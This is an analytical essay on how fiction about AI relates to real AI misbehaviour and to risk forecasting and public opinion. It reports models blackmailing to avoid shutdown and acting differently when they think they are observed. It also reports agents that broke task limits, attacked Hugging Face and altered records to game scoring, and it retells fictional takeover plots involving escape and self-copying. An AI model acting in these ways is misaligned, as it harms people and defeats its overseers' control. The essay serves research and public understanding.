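In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Changing the name changes neither the goal nor the threat, so it should make no difference to an agent that is only working out how to reach its goal, but it would matter to a model that was partly predicting how a certain character would act. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

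The conclusion that science fiction was responsible is an inference, because Anthropic's posts don't describe a Claude trained without science fiction for comparison. The researchers found that stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misaligned behaviour, but this doesn't prove that stories about bad ones had caused it. Many of the new stories also described how a character set healthy boundaries or dealt with self-criticism, and the researchers don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

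### What retraining changed

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. Misaligned behaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for resisting. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, reduced misaligned behaviour about as much, even though the conversations were quite unlike the tests.

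In a separate experiment, researchers used documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, but a model can pass it and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar scenarios, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Newer models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the test. The retraining experiments avoid this problem because their models finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test.

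### Objections to the explanation

The Next Web (2026) describes one reading of Anthropic's account, in which the test resembled stories about cornered AIs and the model continued the pattern. On this reading, the blackmail does not suggest that the model has goals of its own.

The idea that Claude was only continuing a story may be too simple. If it had been, we might expect more blackmail when it recognised the situation as invented, but it blackmailed much less. This isn't conclusive, since a model that says it is being tested may also have learned that tests reward good behaviour. Blackmail is also common in crime fiction and in the news, so a model could have learned it from stories about people. The prompt gave the model a goal, a threat to that goal and a way to remove the threat, which could be enough to lead any capable planner to blackmail. We can't tell from the written reasoning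 whether a model was scheming or imitating a scheming AI, because it would write much the same thing in both cases.

The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, because it traces the problem to a source outside the company. But its researchers also blame a gap in their own safety training, so they are more self-critical than the headlines suggest.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

A better test of the explanation is to change a model's pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained four fairly small language models from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including passages about villains such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra material written by other AI models, including imitation research papers,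 news articles, science fiction and film summaries. AIs behaved badly in the third model's extra material and well in the fourth's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always served an instrumental goal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The extra material covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the rest.

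| What the model read | Misaligned choices on covered questions | Misaligned choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus extra material about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus extra material about good AI | 9% | 6% |

These results support the general claim that training text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI will act. They give much less support to the idea that evil machines in fiction are the main problem. The extra examples of bad AI behaviour added only six percentage points on the questions they covered and nothing on the others. Ordinary web text may already contain so many portrayals of dangerous AIs that adding more makes little difference, but the experiment doesn't test this. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter took out technical writing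 and favourable portrayals as well as hostile ones.

The good examples helped far more than the filter did. The researchers note that many of them show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, whereas the filtered model's training data rarely showed an AI in such a situation. Keeping a model from learning about harmful behavior doesn't necessarily make it safer than teaching it why such behavior is wrong.

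The difference remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. But the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, perhaps because exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written answers is much simpler than working for hours with access to a company's email, but their models weren't capable enough to be tested on the longer task. Training was also too expensive to repeat with different random starting points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

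### Does it matter if the model is imitating?

If Claude blackmailed Kyle because AIs in stories do such things, the test is weak evidence that intelligence by itself leads to a desire to survive. An equally intelligent model trained on different text might have accepted the shutdown. The instrumental argument could still be right, but it would need other evidence, such as the same behaviour in a capable model that had never read about dangerous AI.

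An email threatening to expose Kyle's affair would do him the same harm whether the model that wrote it was trying to preserve itself or imitating a character. An imitating model might even be harder to predict, because a situation could lead it to act out a story that its developers had never considered.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the behaviour comes from the text a model was trained on, better training text and examples should help, as they did in both sets of experiments. If it comes from the model's skill at reaching goals, developers may have to deal with it again each time they make a more capable model.

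Stories about evil AI are also unlikely to explain all AI misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer cases in which models working as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. These cases are much less like the usual plot, in which a machine fights to survive.

### Villains and hot messes

Fictional machines usually have consistent goals, as Colossus and Skynet do. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears about misalignment often assume a "supercoherent" AI of this kind. He observed that humans are very intelligent but also a "hot mess" of conflicting habits and changing aims, and suggested that a powerful AI might be the same.

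Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a person who weighs 70 kg steps twice onto each of three faulty bathroom scales.

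| Readings | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 and 75 kg | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| 65 and 75 kg | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 71 and 79 kg | 25 | 16 | 41 | 39% |

An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first scale. The second is more like a machine that causes accidents.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Unlike the single-minded HAL, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

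Harder questions generally take longer, so difficulty could explain part of this result. To check, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent but about as accurate.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They make an exception for badly specified training goals, because a model that learns such a goal well will reliably make the same mistake. Colossus would be an example of such a model.

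The LessWrong writer RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error that is incoherent doesn't measure how large the error is. A scale that reads 69.9 kg and then 70.1 kg for a 70 kg weight has an error-incoherence of 100% but is almost perfect. A superintelligence could make very few mistakes, all of them inconsistent, and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments are compatible with other conclusions.

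In replies to RobertM's post, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and that some of their writing had overstated what it meant for superintelligence. They revised their blog post but defended the paper. They argued that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would make consistent errors, which their method would count as bias.

They also said that they hadn't studied whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt. This is a serious gap if the worry is about a takeover, because an AI could settle on a different bad plan each time it runs and still carry out each one with great persistence.

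### The Hugging Face incident

A few months after the paper appeared, AI agents did act together with great persistence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing many agents on computer security tasks. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives these figures and also examines the agents' motives.

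Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents looked for a way to pass anyway. METR's investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the automated scoring worked. They found that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat. At least one agent refused because it considered the attack malicious, according to a passage quoted on a LessWrong page about the investigation.

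Like machines in a film, the agents broke out of their limits, cooperated in large numbers and tried to alter the records of what they had done. But where the investigators could see a motive for altering the records, it was to fool the scoring program, not people. Nothing in METR's main findings suggests that the agents hated people or wanted to rule them. Unlike Skynet's aim, theirs was modest and could be fully met, yet it led them to attack a company that had nothing to do with setting the test.

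They weren't single-minded maximisers of their own scores either, since some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. They divided up the work and kept at it for days, which is more organised than a hot mess, but they also got into conflicts and sometimes crashed their own runs. They did not find the general cheating method they were looking for during the period METR studied.

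Stories about rebellious machines may have had little to do with the incident. Training that rewards high scores could also teach a model to cheat, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods, including the stories about good AIs, to prevent this. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour had developed in training.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, finds the incident much more alarming than the motive alone would suggest. Writing for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is impressed by the scale of the cooperation and the efforts at concealment. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company and bring newer models into it. They might eventually control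 the company, and by then governments might depend on its systems.

Cotra's percentage is a personal impression, but the sequence she describes doesn't need a machine that wants to rule from the beginning. A commenter on her essay suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete a task, and that hiding information became useful along the way. Even on this milder account, Cotra's worry remains, because control over the scoring, the computers or the company could become useful in the same way.

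The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text. The investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and Cotra's forecast depends on that.

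## Can a story be evidence about AI risk?

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His essay that year, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, argues that these are bad places to start, since the events in a story happen only because a writer chose them. In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 define the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction.

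### Why a plot is not a forecast

Yudkowsky thinks people treat films as history, as if the events had happened on another planet very like Earth. He doesn't claim that they believe what they see, and points out that viewers of the Terminator films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997. But when one person suggests building a very intelligent AI, another may ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing something similar. Someone had argued that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent, because a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had such a connection and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a person who didn't exist.

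A novelist has to decide details such as which weapon the hero is carrying, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, and admit to knowing nothing about the rest. A story contains hundreds of such decisions, and a short label like "the *Matrix* scenario" makes them look like a single idea.

Starting from a film also skips most of the work of finding a plausible hypothesis. Suppose a detective is looking for a thief in a town of 1,024 people, and each good clue halves the number of suspects. Eight clues leave four suspects, and two more identify the thief. A detective who begins by asking whether Mr Brown did it, with no clue pointing to him, has skipped eight of the ten steps. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about people who begin by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*. Even if the answer is "no", the argument takes up time on one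 of a huge number of possibilities. The argument also draws attention to armies and who would win, and away from how many kinds of artificial mind there could be.

His evidence that people reason like this comes mostly from his own conversations, so it can't show how common the habit is. The logical point holds either way, because the real danger from AI would be the same if James Cameron had made Skynet change its mind.

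Five years earlier, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had warned of "good-story bias". If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the chances of futures that make good stories, because they feel familiar. Bostrom argues that humanity going extinct without warning may be much more likely than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but films rarely show it because it would be less entertaining. He suggests giving dull possibilities more weight and dramatic ones less.

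Correcting for good-story bias could make AI look either safer or more dangerous. Audiences like to see people win, so the correction should reduce our confidence in a human victory as well as in a robot war. Bostrom thought it might even increase our estimate of the total probability of a catastrophe. However, he introduced the bias as a supposition and gave no way to calculate the size of the correction.

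### Ten likely steps

A story can seem likely because each of its steps does. Suppose that a company builds a very capable AI, the AI develops a goal nobody intended, its makers don't notice, it gets access to the internet, it copies itself, it steals money, it hires people, they build a weapon for it, governments fail to stop them, and the weapon works. If these ten steps are independent and each has an 80% chance, the chance of the whole story is

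0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%.

| Number of steps | Chance of the whole story at 80% a step | At 95% a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

Adding an event to a story can make it feel more likely, although it can never make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario required an extra event. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the scenario a better story.

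Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a takeover seem too unlikely. The steps in a takeover story are rarely independent, because an AI clever enough to escape unnoticed is probably clever enough to steal money. The right figure for each step is its probability if all the earlier ones have happened, which may be much closer to 95% than to 80%. The overall probability of a takeover can also be high even if one detailed plot is improbable, because an AI could take over in other ways. If there were five independent routes, each with an 11% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 43%.

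People commit the same fallacy in reverse when they dismiss a risk because they have seen it in a film. *Contagion* (2011) didn't make pandemics less likely. Someone who calls AI takeover "just science fiction" is using a story as evidence against the risk.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Many people who worry about AI try to avoid this reaction by rejecting the comparison. On a podcast in March 2021, Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was real. Piper said AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*. She added that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on the subject by making it seem ridiculous.

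In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) argues that the comparison is accurate. Skluug reduces the serious argument for AI risk to two claims: people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. These claims also make the Terminator films plausible enough to enjoy. In skluug's view, an advocate who begins by rejecting the comparison takes away the one thing the listener already understands and makes them feel stupid for mentioning it.

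Critics who complain about hatred also misremember the films. In both explanations given in the first two films, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, an instrumental reason much like the one in Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. skluug suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an agent of the machines gives an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague.

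skluug accepts that the time travel is absurd, and that Skynet is not very impressive as a superintelligence. It fights people on roughly equal terms and never does anything especially clever. But this would make the real danger "worse than Terminator", not unlike it.

Other researchers expect AI to cause a catastrophe in a different way. Paul Christiano, for example, described two scenarios, which a Vox article by Dylan Matthews used to argue that an AI disaster would be creepier than *Terminator*. Matthews took the AIs' search for "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence more broadly, with control of the military as a central example, and that his second scenario was more like the film.

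skluug also thinks denying the resemblance is bad strategy. Someone who promises that the danger is nothing like the film, and then describes machines killing everyone, will sound either confused or evasive. A famous film can also help a cause. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, together with a real comet that hit Jupiter, with helping to win support for tracking asteroids. Ord himself doubts that other risks could easily repeat this success.

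Yglesias sided with skluug in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He points out that the relevant part of the films is Skynet starting the war, which happens off screen, and not Arnold Schwarzenegger's android. He also praises the series for its politics. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor believes that destroying one company's research will prevent the war, but the third film shows that this only delayed it. Yglesias concludes that countries competing for military advantage won't simply stop building powerful AI, so someone has to work out how to make it safe.

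His summary shows how easily people can misremember a film in a way that fits their argument. He says Skynet had "some kind of instruction to eliminate threats", but the speech he quotes from the first film doesn't mention one. Adding the instruction makes Skynet an example of a badly specified goal, so the film seems closer to the theory than it is.

| | In the Terminator films | In the serious argument |
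|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The military gives Skynet its weapons and can't take them back | AI systems gain power that people can't take back |
| Shutdown | In the 1991 film, Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off | Staying switched on helps with almost any goal |
| Hatred | Viewers often remember it, but the characters describe self-defence | Unnecessary; people may simply be in the way |
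| Robot armies | Machines fight people for decades | Unnecessary; a superintelligence would probably have better methods |
| Human victory | The resistance is winning by 2029 | Nothing guarantees one |

The last two rows give the best reason to be careful with the comparison. People who picture androids with guns may conclude that we should ban armed robots, or that soldiers could win a war against them. Busy officials may decide the subject is silly before they hear the argument, or suspect that its supporters got the idea from films. skluug called the usual denials "fundamentally dishonest", but later accepted that this was too idealistic, because whether one thing is "like" another is largely subjective. A fair short answer is probably that the risk is "like Skynet, but without the robots".

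### Three stories written as arguments

Some writers have tried to make fiction more useful by building a story around claims they are willing to defend. Three well-known examples end, or can end, in human extinction, so they at least avoid the happy ending that Bostrom complained about.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen based *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) on published research in machine learning. A researcher starts an automated search for better learning programs and goes to a bar. The section headings give the time since then, from one second to one month. During the first night, the program, called HQU, suddenly becomes much more capable and understands that it is an agent in a world and that its reward is a number in a computer.

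HQU's goal is to make that number as large as possible. It has read an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips, and gives a 0.001% chance to being Clippy itself. It also works out how much reward Clippy could get by seizing the computers that set the reward. A 0.001% chance of a billion is worth 10,000 on average, so it can outweigh a smaller reward that is certain. HQU starts to act a little like Clippy, treats its own actions as evidence that it is Clippy, and escapes through a badly written website.

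By the end of the first week, the AI has stolen cryptocurrency, rented computers, broken into about a billion more, set people against one another online and trained a far more capable successor. Hiding for years would have been safer if nobody had noticed its escape, but it can't be certain of that, so it hurries. After a month it turns to space, because it can't rule out that another civilisation will threaten its computers. The agent in section three followed the same reasoning when it kept checking its hundred paperclips.

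Gwern anticipated Anthropic's suggestion, made about Claude four years later, that an AI might learn to misbehave from stories about evil AIs. The rest of the plot depends on a lot of luck, including a sudden leap in ability while nobody is watching. Technically minded critics couldn't work out HQU's design from the description, and asked why slightly weaker programs in the same world hadn't already caused havoc. Some of the hacking is also doubtful, since the flaw in the cryptocurrency involves a type of arithmetic that cryptocurrencies don't use.

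*AI 2027* (April 2025) is much slower and more political. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also worked on *AI 2027*, so that judgment is not independent.

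In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. Its systems take over programming early in 2027, then research, and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. Training has left one of them, Agent-4, with a mixture of drives, such as succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, rather than a single aim. It treats human rules as constraints to work around. Researchers find evidence that it is misaligned, but a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 the AIs kill humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, replaces Agent-4 with systems that people can monitor more easily, and keeps control, although a small committee ends up with enormous power.

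The argument depends mostly on two steps: automated programming must speed up research enough to produce superintelligence within about a year, and competition must make it very hard to stop. In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questioned a later step, arguing that a world with such advanced technology would also have much better defences against disease and hacking, so one AI couldn't easily kill everyone.

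In June 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal criticized the forecasting model behind the dates. In one version of the model, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, infinitely many of them fit into 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. The predicted task length therefore becomes infinite in about four years whatever AI can do at the start, so the data on present systems have very little influence on the forecast. The group has since built a new model.

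Yudkowsky has also written a scenario of his own, with Nate Soares. Several chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) follow Sable, an AI built by an invented company called Galvanic. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on a huge number of chips to work on difficult mathematical problems. Sable's training has accidentally given it strange preferences, none of which requires people to be alive. It works out that further training would change these preferences, and finds a way to protect them. After its release, it secretly copies itself, gathers money and human helpers, and eventually spreads a disease that leaves the survivors dependent on it for treatment. It delays making itself more intelligent because a smarter successor might not share its preferences, which gives Sable an alignment problem of its own.

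Yudkowsky and Soares don't present Sable as a prediction. They compare the future to an ice cube in hot water, which will certainly melt even though nobody can say where each molecule will go. This is a reasonable answer to the multiplication argument, because their claim is about the outcome rather than the route. It also means that the story can't support their conclusion, so the case for it has to come from the rest of the book.

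In his review, Alexander disliked that the story relies on an invented technical breakthrough to make Sable suddenly much more capable. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument depends on a sudden leap in ability but gives little reason to expect one.

| | The AI's goal | Speed | Steps that carry the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern's story | The largest possible reward | A night to escape, about a week to overwhelm humanity | A sudden leap in ability; a plan to seize the reward; more computers bring more intelligence |
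| *AI 2027* | A mixture of drives left by training | About a year from automated programming to superintelligence; extinction in 2030 in one ending | AI speeds up AI research; competition discourages a pause |
| Sable | Many strange preferences | A night to form its plans, much longer to carry them out | A sudden leap in ability; hidden preferences survive training; secret copies escape control |

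Only Gwern's AI resembles the single-minded machine of popular fiction. The other two stories reach extinction with an AI that wants many things.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Gwern set his story in "20XX", and Sable's story has no firm dates either, but *AI 2027* has enough dates and numbers for its creators to check its predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. It judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

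| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the results. Averaging the fifteen predictions separately gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. The result for one important measure, the length of programming task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, depends on which forecast one compares it with. That length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group first published, which contained an error.

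The group also used the 65% figure to adjust its timetable. In the scenario, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which shifted those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

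Its forecasts have since shifted again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

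These are respectable results for a forecast that many readers took for science fiction, but the forecasters assessed themselves. Other people who followed AI closely made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which participants predicted the year's AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project, these participants also overestimated scores on the programming test (88% by December, against an actual 81%) and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

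The scenario's predictions that people can check so far are the least controversial ones. Even if revenue and test scores follow the scenario exactly, that makes Agent-4's betrayal more likely only if they are also evidence for the steps that lead to it.

The best early test of such a step is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, software research is going 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Anthropic found no sustained doubling, but that doesn't quite settle whether the scenario is on track, because 1.9 is just under 2. The group's own grading put this measure behind schedule. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts attributed this mostly to the group lowering its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, rather than to slow progress since then.

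### What makes a scenario testable

Stating assumptions separately from the plot lets readers reject one assumption without rejecting everything. Someone who accepts that AI will soon do most programming, but thinks research will still have to wait for experiments, can identify exactly where they disagree with *AI 2027*. Someone who finds Skynet implausible has no similar assumption to reject, because Cameron never had to explain how it learns.

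A scenario that gives dates can be shown to be wrong, but it should give probabilities too. *AI 2027* placed its main milestones in roughly the year its creators then thought most likely, though their median dates were later. Even the most likely year can be improbable. If 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't come in 2027. Many readers still took the title as a firm prediction, as people tend to do when a story has only one timeline.

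Probabilities also make it possible to score forecasts fairly. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and vivid writing doesn't affect the score. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster has to average below 0.25 over many predictions to show any skill.

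A forecast can be harder to test when it depends on conditions. The August 2026 forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible, so a missed date might mean only that a company or government slowed it down.

Alternative endings show which decision the writer thinks matters most. In *AI 2027* it is whether to continue after finding signs of misalignment, and a reader who would choose differently can see what the writers expect to follow. But the two endings are only two of many possible futures, and readers can't judge from them how worried to be without a probability for each.

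The AI's hidden motive is the hardest part of the story to test. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that it grades predictions about benchmarks and revenue strictly, but that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. An AI that hides its goals until it can win would, until then, look much like one with nothing to hide. Researchers can test parts of the story earlier, such as whether models behave differently when they think nobody is watching. Claude Opus 4 did this in the blackmail experiment, but that shows only that one step of the plot is possible.

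## What does the public believe about AI risk?

Many people in Britain were uneasy about powerful computers several years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel for *Scary Robots* (2019) and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. Hardly anyone at the time had held a long conversation with an AI, so people must have formed their ideas about advanced AI mostly from news, films and each other.

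The researchers wrote a sentence for each of the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. They asked people whether they had heard each idea before, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely they thought it was to come true. In the table, scores of 1–3 count as concerned and 8–10 as excited or likely.

| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
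|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Immortality | Improve medicine so much that we live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
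| Alienation | Make us prefer its company to other people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Obsolescence | Make us over-reliant and replace us in jobs, relationships and social life | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising | Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality caused more excitement than concern. The perfect friend and the stronger military worried more people than they excited, although Cave and Dihal had classed both as hopes. Uprising excited the fewest people, but it caused slightly less concern than alienation or obsolescence. The researchers acknowledge that they mistakenly combined jobs and relationships in the obsolescence sentence, so it is unclear how much of that concern was about work.

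The survey's full sentence for uprising was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." It included no motive, timetable or harm. That description fits Skynet, but it also fits Samantha in *Her* and the Minds that run Banks's Culture, so the 30% who thought it likely were not necessarily expecting a war with machines.

The survey also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% mentioned computers doing things like learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title was in the question, and two named *The Terminator*. Fiction may still have influenced many of the others, because people can describe an idea without remembering where they got it.

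More men (48%) than women (39%) had heard of the uprising idea. Cave and colleagues suggest this may be because science fiction was aimed mainly at teenage boys for most of its history. They were more surprised that people with lower incomes and less education knew the idea less well, because tabloids often illustrate news about AI with pictures of the Terminator.

Worry about AI varied among other countries. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, asked 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 what feelings they associated with AI. "AI takes over" was one of 92 labels the researchers used to sort the answers. Worry was more typical of richer countries. People in Brazil, India and Nigeria were more enthusiastic, though the online samples there were mostly urban.

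### The polls of autumn 2026

By September 2026, real events as well as fiction could inform Americans' views of AI risk. AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the danger to humanity, and Amodei had called for a slower pace. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

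A few days earlier, from 13 to 15 September, the research firm Public First had conducted a poll for Politico, asking 2,064 American adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. The remaining 15% presumably didn't know.

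A journalist could accurately report from these answers that 17% of Americans expect extinction, that 37% see at least a significant risk, or that 63% see at least a moderate one. The answers are also easy to misreport. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) states that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk", but only 26% of respondents chose that answer, and the others in that two-thirds chose a higher one.

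Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The poll surveyed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Its result is compatible with Politico's 17%, because people can worry about something they don't expect to happen.

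In the latest of these polls, the polling company Russian Field and the science magazine *Naked Science* asked 1,800 adults in Russia whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that "more than 60%" called them justified, but the detailed figures, 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather", add up to 59%. The proportion rose with age, from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60.

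| Poll | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 Americans | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain; 63% at least moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 Americans | Have AI companies done enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they haven't |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 Americans | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
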